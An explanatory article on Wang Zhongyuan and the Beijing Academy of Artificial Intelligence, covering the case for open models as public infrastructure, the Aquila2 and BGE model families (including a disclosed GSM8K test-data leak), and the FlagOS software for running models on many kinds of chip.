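# Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI and open-source AI as public infrastructure

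## Wang Zhongyuan's position on open models

Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) is a Chinese computer scientist who has been president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) since February 2024. BAAI is a state-backed non-profit research institute that develops AI models, data sets, software and tests, many of which anyone can download for free. The institute describes this work as building public infrastructure, meaning shared resources for the whole AI field that no single company has much reason to supply. Several of the projects began before Wang arrived, and some of the arguments for giving them away are attributed only to BAAI, not to him.

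Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* that the city of Beijing and China's science ministry backed the founding of BAAI in November 2018. In 2021 the institute launched Wudao, China's first large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text). Researchers from that project now run some of the country's best-known AI start-ups. A president manages BAAI under a governing council chaired by Huang Tiejun, Wang's predecessor as president.

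Wang took all his degrees at Renmin University of China, according to *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)* in labindex, an online directory of AI laboratories. He began his career at Microsoft Research Asia and stayed for more than six years. At Facebook he built a service that matches names in a text to the people or things they stand for. At Meituan, a food-delivery company, he built a large database of facts about food and entertainment, and from 2020 to 2024 he was a vice president for technology at Kuaishou, a short-video company. In *AI浪潮录｜王仲远*, an interview published on 30 November 2026 by 贝壳财经, the financial desk of the Beijing News, Wang traced his return to research partly to a lesson he gave at a primary school in 2023. A girl asked him what children should still learn if AI could do everything. He concluded that people in his field had to advance the technology and make sure it did good, and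 that a research institute was the place to do both.

### Open, closed and in between

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces. Users of a closed model, such as Qwen-3.7 as Alibaba offered it in 2026, send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. When a model has open weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way in late 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses that model to explain that "open source", when applied to AI models, mostly means open weights.

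Open source in the stricter sense also covers the materials others would need to rebuild the model. For example, BAAI released the weights, training code and training data for Bunny, its family of small models that handle images and text. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its first standard for AI in October 2024. According to *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), the standard requires developers to publish the complete code and the parameters, and to explain where the training data came from and how to obtain and process it. Bunny exceeds the standard's data requirement because BAAI released the data itself. Chinese state television has compared a closed model to a restaurant meal that the guest cannot take home. In that comparison, open weights are a dish the guest can take home, and the technical reports and training methods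 are the recipe.

The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the Chinese word 开源 ("open source") can refer to models, data sets, developer tools or research experience. A Chinese laboratory head or politician who praises 开源 is therefore not necessarily promising to release model weights.

### The argument for a public builder

Wang's position starts from BAAI's role, which he described in the November interview as doing research that universities cannot do and companies do not want to do. He said that talent gathers in academia and resources in industry, and that an institute like his must find a place between them. A large training run needs engineers, chips and months of machine time, which few university groups can pay for. A company can pay, but it looks for a return, and it earns little from a tool that helps its rivals as much as itself.

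BAAI also claims that shared software reduces duplicated work. If engineers adapt each of M models separately to each of N kinds of chip, they must do M × N pieces of work. If model developers and chip makers each connect once to a common software layer, the number falls to roughly M + N. For ten models and thirty chips, that is forty pieces of work instead of three hundred. 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), an account of the June conference where Wang gave BAAI's progress report, describes FlagOS, the institute's shared chip software, in these terms.

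A company could also avoid duplicate work by building the common layer and selling it. But BAAI's neutrality matters because a chip maker that owned the layer could favour its own chips, which would give its competitors reason to keep writing their own software and bring the duplicate work back. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), a report on the institute's conference that year, describes BAAI as "leveraging its status as a neutral, non-profit organization" to construct "public infrastructures".

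Once a project is mature enough for a company to run, Wang said, BAAI hands it to the market. Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Liu Zhiyuan and Wang He all worked on BAAI projects before founding Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot AI, ModelBest and the robotics company Galbot, respectively. Asked whether he regretted losing such people, Wang answered with a Chinese saying that means roughly that the success need not be one's own. 贝壳财经's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校* (2026), a short video from June based on interviews with Wang and Huang, describes the same cycle over a longer period, with BAAI working on language models in 2021, leaving that proven approach to companies, and turning by 2026 to world models, which predict how a physical scene will change.

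The argument so far does not show that BAAI should publish weights. An institute could do the early research that universities could not do and companies would not, then license the result to one favoured start-up and keep everything secret. The case for open release also depends on the premise that one laboratory's use of a model or program takes nothing away from another's. Once the public has paid for the work, every restriction on access therefore shuts out users without saving much money. This favours open release, at least where the danger of misuse is small.

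Wang himself has publicly supported the division of labour and the hand-over to the market. He did not compare open with closed models in the November interview, but his conference speeches come closer to the subject. Jiang reported that in June 2024 Wang set out the upgrades to BAAI's open-source technology and told the audience that the institute had made "extraordinary contributions to technologies that propelled the whole industry's development". Synced's report describes BAAI in terms of neutrality and public infrastructures, but does not quote Wang using those terms.

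In its best-known comparison, BAAI says it wants FlagOpen, its collection of open models, data, algorithms, evaluation tools and system software, to become the "Linux of the large model era". Linux is the free core of an operating system that companies and volunteers maintain together, and it runs a large share of the world's servers. The comparison suits BAAI's software well but its models less so. A programmer who speeds up one software routine can send the change back, and everyone gets it with the next version, whereas people who train an open model further usually end up with a separate model. Alibaba's chairman said more than 330,000 models had been derived from the company's Qwen family, according to *潮声丨开源，如何站上AI时代的C位* (吴, 周 and colleagues, 2026). That is a lot of reuse, but the derived models don't combine into a common one, and Alibaba still has to pay to train the next version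 of Qwen.

The premise about what companies will not do has also become dated. By late 2026 Alibaba had released more than 470 open models, with over four billion downloads. BAAI's figures in June were more than 200 models and over one billion downloads. Company engineers now give reasons much like BAAI's. 贾 (2026), in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, reported a panel discussion at that November's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where Feng Wen of the start-up MiniMax said that publishing experimental data and engineering methods spares the whole industry repeated trial and error. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, said that open models help academics who have ideas but lack computing power, and let outsiders serve small languages that the big firms ignore. Gao Xi of DeepSeek wanted human-level AI to arrive sooner. Companies plainly will release models, which leaves non-profits the narrower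 role of doing work with no product in sight and building shared tools that competitors must be able to trust.

Wang said that BAAI in its early years closely resembled OpenAI, which was also a non-profit. OpenAI later became a commercial company, while BAAI remained a non-profit and let commercial companies grow up outside it, an approach he calls the "BAAI model". Wang was comparing the form of the two organisations and did not connect the contrast with OpenAI's practice of keeping its leading models closed. BAAI's non-profit status also does not determine whether the start-ups release their models openly. Moonshot and Z.ai have both released large open models, but Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's writer in May 2026 that the research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models.

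### Who pays for the training

The hardest objection to treating models as a commons is their cost. Linux could grow from small pieces of code, each written at its contributor's own expense, whereas a training run requires a large sum spent at once. Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who favours open release, said in China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) that a laboratory that opens a model gives away money, electricity and computing it has already spent, which is not true of code in the same way.

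It can be hard for any company to recover the cost of training an open model. Suppose training costs a fixed sum and each further copy of the weights costs almost nothing. Once the weights are public, any cloud provider can host the model, and competition pushes the price of using it down towards the cost of running it. The original developer can sell the same service, but its rivals never had to pay for the training. In *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议*, 隆, 刘 and colleagues (2025) identify this conflict between the public character of open source and companies' need for profit.

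People's Daily is more optimistic, and holds that firms can earn enough from cloud services, AI agents and customising models for clients, as some do. But Wang Tiezhen, who managed Asia-Pacific relations at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, asked in 2026 whether open models had reached their "darkest hour". In DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), he blamed a glut of new models, worries about safety, and closed competitors whose falling costs let them compete where open models used to do best. He advised developers to work out quickly how to make money. He also noted that early open models ran on one gaming card, whereas the newest need a rented server with eight top-end chips. Free weights may therefore still be expensive for a small laboratory to use.

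BAAI's answer is that it does not have to recover F from its users. Governments pay for basic research because no single firm can capture the benefit, and they can pay for a training run for the same reason. The city and the ministry backed BAAI's founding. According to labindex, BAAI also has a fund for original research with the Zhongguancun Development Group, a holding company that the city owns. BAAI developed Tele-FLM, a series of language models that it announced in 2024, with the AI research institute of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Wang said in the November interview that the companies BAAI has incubated bring it new research money and remain close partners.

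This is a good answer if BAAI has enough money, but Wang gave no figures for what its funding can cover. He did say that BAAI faces "resource constraints" and that he tries to balance ideals against what the institute has. Training the three Tele-FLM models took 112 servers four months, and BAAI put the computing at only 9 per cent of the industry norm. Public funds can cover projects of that size. It is much less certain that they could cover a model to match the best commercial ones year after year, and BAAI's move away from the language-model race suggests that its leaders do not intend to try.

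The start-ups that fund BAAI can do so only if they earn money or attract investors who expect them to, so the institute's free releases depend partly on commerce elsewhere. Their funding also gives BAAI an interest in the success of particular firms, which is in tension with calling it "neutral", especially when it tests and ranks those firms' models alongside everyone else's.

### Openness as state policy

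BAAI argues for open models in a country whose central government promotes openness. The 2021 five-year plan encouraged institutions to publish their code to speed up technical progress. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping made four proposals for international AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first was to keep to openness and shared benefit, as 央视网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) reported on state television. In November, the organisers of the Wuzhen conference put "open source" first in their official theme, as 吴 and colleagues noted.

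This support is broad and rather loose. Xi used the slogan 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which dates from 2017 and which state media have applied to cloud computing, data sets and chip designs as well as models. The Strategist reads it as a general commitment to sharing that leaves room to withhold any particular model. The chair's statement from the same conference called open source an important path to inclusive development, but also asked governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. Reuters had reported closed-door meetings between officials and laboratories about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Alibaba's conduct shows both pressures. It kept Qwen-3.7 closed, then announced two days after Xi's speech that Qwen-3.8 would be open.

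Tang Jie, a founder who came out of BAAI's projects, had already argued in People's Daily in 2025 that the industry should walk on "two legs", with open source to develop the ecosystem and closed source to protect national security. BAAI's software and data sets fit easily within such a policy, but a very powerful model might not. An institute that depends on public money would have less freedom than a private company to publish such a model against the government's wishes.

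## Aquila and BGE: BAAI's open language and embedding models

In 2023 BAAI released two families of open models, Aquila and BGE (BAAI General Embedding). Aquila's Chinese-English language models competed with Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, but later generations of Qwen and Llama surpassed them. BGE helps software find documents relevant to a question. Developers built it into search systems around the world and had downloaded it more than 20 million times by April 2024. Both projects began before Wang became president.

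### Aquila2

BAAI published the second generation, Aquila2, in late 2023, in versions with 7, 34 and 70 billion weights. Each came as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and as a chat model, which was trained further to follow instructions.

Developers at the time usually trained a model on one fixed mixture of data. BAAI changed the mixture during training, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024). It first trained the 34-billion-parameter model on 523 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from the web, to teach it the two languages. For the next 1,053 billion, the engineers cut the share of web pages and added textbooks, papers and other dense material. The last 298 billion included academic data sets that they had rewritten as questions and answers. Throughout, they tracked the model's prediction error, its scores on standard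 tests and how much its weights were changing, and adjusted the data when progress levelled off.

BAAI ran short of money for its largest model, which it labelled experimental. The model was trained on about 1.27 trillion tokens, compared with 1.87 trillion for the 34-billion-parameter version. It scored 53.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, while the smaller model scored 73.7. The smaller model averaged 72.2 over twenty Chinese and English tests, compared with 68.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, although Zhang and colleagues had no Llama score for two of the tests.

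Anyone can download Aquila2's weights and training code, but the release is not open source in the stricter sense. In *AquilaChat* (2026), the European Open Source AI Index found that BAAI had described the sources of the 70-billion-parameter chat model's pre-training data but not the instructions it used to make the chat version. BAAI also wrote its own licence for the series, with a separate one for the 70-billion-parameter model, so companies have to read an unfamiliar contract before using Aquila2. The Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence.

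### The leaked test questions

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that developers use to test reasoning. A score on its 1,319 test problems means little if the model was trained on them. In a note on Aquila2's download page, BAAI (2023) announced that all 1,319 were in the training data. They were part of a mathematics collection of more than two million examples, recommended by a team that BAAI had worked with several times. The collection had been checked for duplicates and general quality, but not for GSM8K's test problems. BAAI withdrew its GSM8K score and searched all two trillion tokens of its data for 21 other test sets, but its note does not give the results.

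*Skywork* (2023), a paper on the rival Chinese model Skywork-13B, reported signs of the leak from outside BAAI. It compared models' loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on GSM8K's test problems, its training problems (which developers may use) and new problems that GPT-4 had written in the same style. A model that has seen none of the problems should have roughly the same loss on all three sets, as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did, with 1.36, 1.38 and 1.33. Aquila2-34B had a loss of 1.29 on the new problems but only 0.78 on the test problems. For the thirteen other models, the loss on the test problems was never more than 0.11 below the loss on the new ones.

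Aquila2's loss on the training problems was even lower, at 0.39. Several rivals, including Qwen, showed the same pattern. Training on these problems breaks no rule, but it makes scores hard to compare. Skywork's developers demonstrated the effect by training an early, weak version of their own model on one billion tokens of test-like material. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, but it got worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese text. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) found signs of similar training on MATH, a harder set. Aquila2-34B was given five passages to complete from each of 3,000 training problems and got at least four right on 1,637 problems. Yi-34B, a Chinese model of the same size, did so on 166. Part of Aquila2's lead over Llama 2 therefore probably came from training on test-like material.

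BAAI's monitoring was poorly suited to catching the leak, because leaked questions raise the scores its engineers were watching. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes the same problem. Outsiders had found material from another test, GPQA, in that model's training data. Its scores had climbed slowly, and its developers could not tell the rise from ordinary learning. Those outsiders could inspect the training data, whereas Skywork's developers had to infer Aquila2's leak from the model's behaviour.

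BAAI was more open about the mistake than it had to be. It named the cause and the number of questions involved, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues asked readers to leave Aquila2's GSM8K results out of comparisons. Such leaks remain common. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out GSM8K's test problems in order, with worked solutions.

### Tele-FLM and OpenSeek

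BAAI updated the 7-billion-parameter Aquila2 in June 2024, raising the text it could handle from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (BAAI, 2024). By then the institute was also working with China Telecom on Tele-FLM. The engineers trained a model with 52 billion parameters, then enlarged it to 102 billion and later to a trillion, so that each larger model started from what the smaller one had learned. They published the 52-billion-parameter model's weights, along with the loss curves, settings and data proportions from its training. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) expresses the hope that this would spare other developers some trial and error.

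BAAI's next language-model project, OpenSeek, started under Wang. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the code, *OpenSeek* (2025), dates the repository to 14 February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its open R1 model. BAAI wanted to unite open-source developers worldwide to build models that "surpass DeepSeek". One inspiration was BigScience, a 2021–22 project in which more than a thousand researchers built a multilingual model.

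OpenSeek's first phase produced a model with 1.4 billion weights, of which 0.4 billion are active at a time, making it tiny compared with R1, which has 671 billion. In *OpenSeek Project Phase I Completion Announcement & Phase II Preview*, the project team published its logs and settings, along with a procedure for repeating the training in fewer than five steps. For the second phase, it planned a competition whose finalists would jointly train a 16-billion-weight model on DeepSeek-V3's design, which the small model already used. BAAI released *OpenSeek-Small-v1-Baseline* under OpenMDW, a standard permissive licence for models, instead of the custom terms it had attached to Aquila. A university group can learn a good deal from a training run it can afford to repeat, but nothing OpenSeek had released by mid-2026 threatened DeepSeek.

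### How an embedding model works

A language model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and won't include a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by first using a model such as BGE to find passages relevant to the user's question, then giving them to the language model to answer from.

A BGE model turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (1,024 in the largest of the original models). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. To search a million passages, a program computes all their vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the program computes its vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

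*C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of the first BGE models. In pre-training, the model compresses a text with parts missing into one vector, and a deliberately weak second network has to rebuild the original text from that vector. Because the second network can do little by itself, the model learns to pack as much of the meaning as possible into the vector.

Contrastive training then teaches it which texts belong together. Xiao and colleagues collected 100 million pairs of Chinese texts, such as a headline and its article or a question and its answer. For each pair, the model tries to minimise this loss:

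L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two matching texts, each s⁻ is the similarity between one of them and a text that doesn't match, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The loss falls when the embeddings of matching texts move closer together and those of non-matching texts move apart.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the question "How do I reset my password?" has the vector (1, 0). The right passage, on recovering an account, has (0.8, 0.6). A passage on choosing a strong password has (0.6, 0.8), and one on swimming-pool opening hours has (0, 1). Every vector has length one, so the cosine similarity of the question to each passage is the passage's first number, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. With τ set to 0.1, the three exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e⁰ = 1. The right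 passage has 2,981/3,385 ≈ 0.88 of the total, so the loss is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0.4 and 0, the right passage's share rises to 0.993 and the loss drops to about 0.007.

The strong-password passage contributed 403 to the sum and the swimming pool 1, so nearly all of the training correction applies to the near miss. Large batches help because the other texts in a batch serve as wrong answers, and a bigger batch is more likely to contain near misses. When Xiao and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 pairs to 19,200, the retrieval score rose from 57.3 to 63.9.

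The final training stage used about 838,000 higher-quality labelled pairs. Each pair came with one wrong answer chosen to be hard to tell from the right one, and a short instruction before the query specified the type of task. This stage raised the average score across all tasks from 59.0 to 64.0.

The best earlier model averaged 58.8 on the same Chinese tests, and OpenAI's Ada-002 averaged 53.0. But Xiao and colleagues had assembled the Chinese suite themselves. On MTEB, an existing English suite, the largest English BGE model had a much smaller lead, scoring 64.2 to the next-best model's 63.1.

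### BGE-M3 and its three kinds of search

BGE-M3 followed in early 2024. It covers more than 100 languages and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, trained it to support three kinds of search that had usually required separate models:

- Dense retrieval compares one vector for the question with one for the passage, as in the password example. It copes well with paraphrase but can blur details such as a product code.
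- Sparse retrieval gives every word a weight for its importance. The score adds up, over the words that question and passage share, the product of the two weights. If "E42" has weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and "printer" has 0.2 and 0.3, a passage containing both scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26. With "printer" alone it would score 0.06.
- Multi-vector retrieval keeps a vector for every token. For each token in the question it finds the most similar token in the passage, then averages these best similarities. This is expensive, so Chen and colleagues used it only to re-order the 200 best results of the dense search.

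Training one model for all three kinds of search is difficult because what improves one can harm another. Chen and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains each kind of search to match the model's own combined scores. They added the dense score, the multi-vector score and 0.3 times the sparse score, and converted the totals for the candidate passages into probabilities. Each kind of search then learned to match those probabilities, alongside the ordinary contrastive loss. If the combined scores give the right passage 0.70, a near miss 0.25 and an irrelevant text 0.05, the dense search learns that the near miss is partly relevant, which a right-or-wrong label would not show. The method works because the three searches make different mistakes, so their combined score is usually more accurate than any one of them. Self-distillation raised sparse retrieval's score on MIRACL, a test in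 18 languages, from 36.7 to 53.9. Dense and multi-vector retrieval gained about a point or less.

| | MIRACL (question and passage in the same language) | MKQA (question in another language, passage in English) | MLDR (long documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.2 | 75.1 | 52.5 |
| Sparse | 53.9 | 45.3 | 62.2 |
| Multi-vector | 70.5 | 75.3 | 57.6 |
| All three | 71.5 | 75.5 | 65.0 |
| Best earlier method tested | 66.6 | 70.9 | 53.6 |

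All scores are out of 100, but the tests use different measures, so only scores in the same column can be compared. Sparse retrieval does best of the three on long documents, where dense retrieval has to represent thousands of words with a single vector. It does badly across languages because a Thai question and an English passage share hardly any words.

BGE-M3 had an advantage on two of these tests, because its training data included MIRACL's training portion and Chen and colleagues built MLDR themselves. On NarrativeQA, which other researchers built from long English texts, BGE-M3's dense search scored 48.7, below the 51.6 of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Combining all three kinds of search raised BGE-M3's score to 61.7, so the case for the model rests more on the combination than on dense search alone.

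### Why BGE spread

BGE's small size gave it an advantage over Aquila. At two bytes per weight, Aquila2-34B needs about 68 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold. The original BGE models have 24, 102 and 326 million weights, so even the largest needs only about 0.65 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. BAAI also released BGE under the MIT licence, which lets companies build it into commercial products with almost no conditions, and published the training data and recipe for anyone who wanted to adapt the models.

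Developers often came across BGE in tools and services they already used. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for connecting language models to documents, supported it, and Synced reported that by June 2024 Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Microsoft and Amazon offered it through their cloud services. An embedding model is also easier to adopt than a chat model, because users never see it and a company can combine BGE with whichever language model it prefers, including a closed one.

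Newer open models have overtaken the original BGE models and BGE-M3 on general leaderboards. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 Embedding series, for example, builds on a much stronger language model. But older embedding models can stay in use for a long time because vectors from different models are not comparable. A company that switches has to recompute the vector for every stored document, and a slightly higher leaderboard score may not justify that work.

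### What the download figures show

In June 2024, BAAI reported that its open models had been downloaded 47.55 million times in total. Jiang described these as downloads of large language models and compared them with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3 on Hugging Face. It is badly misleading to infer from this that BAAI's language models were about forty times as popular as Meta's. BGE, which is an embedding model and not a large language model, accounted for more than 20 million downloads by April. Llama 3 had also been out for only about eight weeks, whereas BAAI's total covered many models, some of them released long before. BGE averaged about 2.5 million downloads a month over its first eight months, roughly four times Llama 3's 0.6 million or so, but this still compares a small component with a complete chatbot.

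A download counter records requests for files, not how many people use a model or how often. An automated test that downloads BGE afresh for each run may add a hundred downloads a day, while a company that saves one copy and searches ten million documents with it adds one. Customers who use BGE through a cloud service may add none. Small models are more likely to have inflated counts because programmers can easily download them repeatedly. Users must share their contact details before they can download *OpenSeek-Mid-v1* (2026), which probably reduces its count.

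The billion downloads that BAAI announced in June 2026 imply an average of about 40 million a month over the previous two years, if the institute counted the same way both times. Downloads are spread very unevenly across the 200 models, which average five million each. In mid-2026, BAAI's Hugging Face page showed 101 recent downloads for BGE-VL-Screenshot, a later model in the BGE family, and 465 for one of BAAI's image generators. The older BGE models probably account for much of the billion, but 雷峰网 reported the total without a breakdown by model.

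## FlagOpen and FlagOS: shared software for many kinds of chip

FlagOS is BAAI's free software for running AI models on chips from different makers. It grew out of FlagOpen, a collection of models, data and tools that BAAI launched in 2023 and upgraded to version 2.0 in June 2024. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice president and chief engineer, started FlagOS and is its main public advocate. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites FlagOpen as an example of Chinese research institutes putting more effort into tools and infrastructure instead of trying to build the best single model.

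BAAI launched FlagOS 1.5 on 26 September 2025 with support from Beijing's development and reform commission, according to Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025). Version 2.0 followed on 27 March 2026. CCTV's *AI open-source system FlagOS 2.0 released at ZGC Forum* (2026) credits 23 institutions with developing it. 纯钧's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026) reported that FlagOS then supported 25 chips from 16 makers. By June, version 2.1 supported 32 chips from 18 makers, and version 2.2, released on 30 September, supported chips from 21 makers.

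### Why a model doesn't run on every chip

An AI model is a long sequence of operators, basic computations such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Each operator needs a program that suits the chip. Suppose a chip has to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The matrices sit in a large, slow memory, while the chip's arithmetic units work from a fast memory far too small to hold them. Programmers therefore divide the result into square tiles and compute each one separately. Tiles of 128 by 128 form a 32 by 32 grid, so the chip fetches each input number from slow memory 32 times. If its fast memory only has room for tiles of 64 by 64, it has to fetch each number 64 times. The best tile size therefore differs from chip to chip, as do many similar choices.

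Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, works only on Nvidia's chips. It has been in development for 20 years and contains thousands of interfaces, according to 字母榜's *祝铭明八年搓出KUDA，真能击穿英伟达的护城河吗？* (2026). Customers who switch to a rival's chip, even a cheaper one, have to replace the CUDA programs they rely on.

One way round this is to imitate CUDA, so that existing programs run elsewhere. KUDA, a hobby project by the head of a Chinese smart-glasses company, does this for chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom. Its core is only about five thousand lines of code, and 字母榜 concludes that it cannot replace CUDA. BAAI instead rewrites the operators in Triton, an open-source language in which programmers describe what should happen to each tile and leave most of the chip's details to a compiler. The documentation of FlagOS describes these main components:

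- FlagGems is the library of operators, written in Triton and extensions of it.
- FlagTree is the compiler, which translates Triton programs into instructions for each maker's chips.
- FlagCX handles communication between chips. A large model has to be spread over many of them, and they constantly exchange partial results. If four chips have computed 3, 5, 2 and 6, for example, all four may need the total, 16, before they can go on. FlagCX uses each maker's own communication software where it can and adds a way for chips of different makes to work together.
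- FlagScale is a toolkit for training models and for running them once they are trained. It builds on popular open-source frameworks such as Megatron-LM and vLLM.
- Plug-ins connect those frameworks to FlagOS's core libraries, so that developers can keep the tools they know.

Developers do not have to use FlagOS for everything. The plug-in for Transformer Engine, an Nvidia library that speeds up training, can use FlagOS's version of an operator, the chip maker's version or the standard one in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework. If the first version it tries fails, it tries another.

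### What M + N leaves out

A shared layer can replace M × N separate adaptations with about M + N connections, mainly because models have many operators in common. FlagOS now has 1,454 operators. If 21 chip makers each wrote their own version of every operator, they would need more than 30,000 programs in total. Lin said that few chip makers other than Nvidia could maintain an open operator library of that size on their own.

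M + N is too optimistic, however, because it assumes that nobody has to do any further work on a particular model and chip once both are connected. Suppose that a separate adaptation takes ten weeks of an engineer's time, that connecting a model or a chip to the shared layer also takes ten weeks, and that each combination then needs one week of tuning. The total with a shared layer is

10 × (M + N) + M × N

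For ten models and thirty chips, this comes to 400 + 300 = 700 weeks, compared with 3,000 without the layer. For a hundred models, it is 1,300 + 3,000 = 4,300 weeks, compared with 30,000. The layer still saves most of the work, but tuning accounts for 70 per cent of what remains. A shared layer therefore has to reduce the time spent on tuning as well as on connection.

Even with a common language, engineers have to adapt the compiler to each chip. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) describes this work for an Intel chip. On matrix multiplication, the extended Triton reached 94 to 96 per cent of the speed of Intel's specialised library. That is close enough for many users, although a 5 per cent loss would matter in a large data centre.

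BAAI's releases also show that FlagOS can support a chip without supporting every model on it. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in 2026, FlagOS initially supported the model on four chips, and FlagOS developers published a separate package for each, including MetaX's C550.

In an interview by 高 (2026), *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, Lin estimated that a chip maker needs one or two engineers for two to three weeks to connect its chips to the main frameworks through FlagOS's plug-ins. The FlagOS community then keeps up with new versions of those frameworks, work that would otherwise occupy a permanent team at each chip maker.

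### Qwen3.8 on nine makers' chips

On 13 August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active at a time. According to 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配*, FlagOS's developers had it running the same day on chips from Nvidia and eight Chinese companies: T-Head (Alibaba's chip business), Huawei, Moore Threads, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Hygon, Tsingmicro and Enflame.

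The model's size made this a demanding test. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 4.8 terabytes. A server with sixteen of T-Head's 96-gigabyte cards holds about 1.5 terabytes, so the weights alone need four servers. FlagOS also offers a version with one byte per weight, which would fit on two servers, although the lower precision can make the model's answers worse. The developers checked that the model remained accurate on each chip, but the announcement did not cover speed.

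Same-day support also requires co-operation from the company releasing the model. Lin said chip makers can now wait until FlagOS has adapted a model and its developer has released it, then announce support immediately. This suggests that FlagOS's engineers often get models before the public does. A small developer without such a relationship might wait longer for support.

### The results for version 2.2

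BAAI published detailed results for FlagOS 2.2, which appear in 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026).

| Measure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operators | 1,454, up from 564 | Total across nine libraries |
| Operator speed | Up 27% overall | More than 1,000 operators on ten chips |
| GLM-5.3-Flash on Huawei's older Ascend 910B | 17,360 tokens per second, up from 8,520 (2.04 times) | Replayed agent tasks, counting cached input |
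| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's H100 | Text generation 18–20% faster | Long coding tasks |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on T-Head's 810E | Text generation 83–92% faster | Compared with the chip's native version of the same framework |
| Machine-generated operators | 416 of 765 met the standard | Accurate on at least five Chinese chips, with over 80% of the native operator's speed |

The 27 per cent speed-up applies to the improved operators, not to whole models. If those operators take up 60 per cent of a model's running time, the new running time is 0.4 + 0.6/1.27 ≈ 0.87 of the old, so the model runs about 15 per cent faster. The total number of operators is also a poor guide to how many run well on any one chip. BAAI's counts are not entirely consistent, since 雷峰网 reported more than 600 operators in June, before version 2.2 supposedly raised the total from 564.

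The Ascend result is more useful to someone who already owns the chips, but it measures how much work the service can handle, not how fast it generates text. The count includes cached input, which is text the system has already processed and can reuse with little computation. An agent that rereads a long file at every step can therefore add thousands of tokens to the count while generating only a few words. Both the old and new figures include these tokens, so the doubling is still meaningful for that kind of task.

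BAAI also estimated the cost of running GLM-5.3-Flash on rented 910B servers. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, a million tokens of output and the accompanying input would cost 59.27 yuan, compared with 73.55 yuan from a commercial service. The estimate assumes the servers generating the text are always fully loaded. If they were busy less than about 81 per cent of the time, the commercial service would be cheaper. Small and medium-sized Chinese computing centres use only 10 to 15 per cent of their capacity, according to a 2025 government plan cited in 环球网's *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座* (2026). For most of them, finding customers would matter more than doubling the software's speed.

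FlagOS sped up DeepSeek's model much more on T-Head's chip than on Nvidia's, probably because Nvidia's software was already well tuned. A shared library should help most on chips whose own software is less well tuned.

The 765 machine-generated operators came from KernelGen, a BAAI tool that writes an operator from a description, tests it on real chips and tunes it. KernelGen could greatly reduce the tuning term in the M × N sum. But 349 of the operators, or 46 per cent, did not meet BAAI's standard, which allowed an operator to run almost a fifth slower than the native one.

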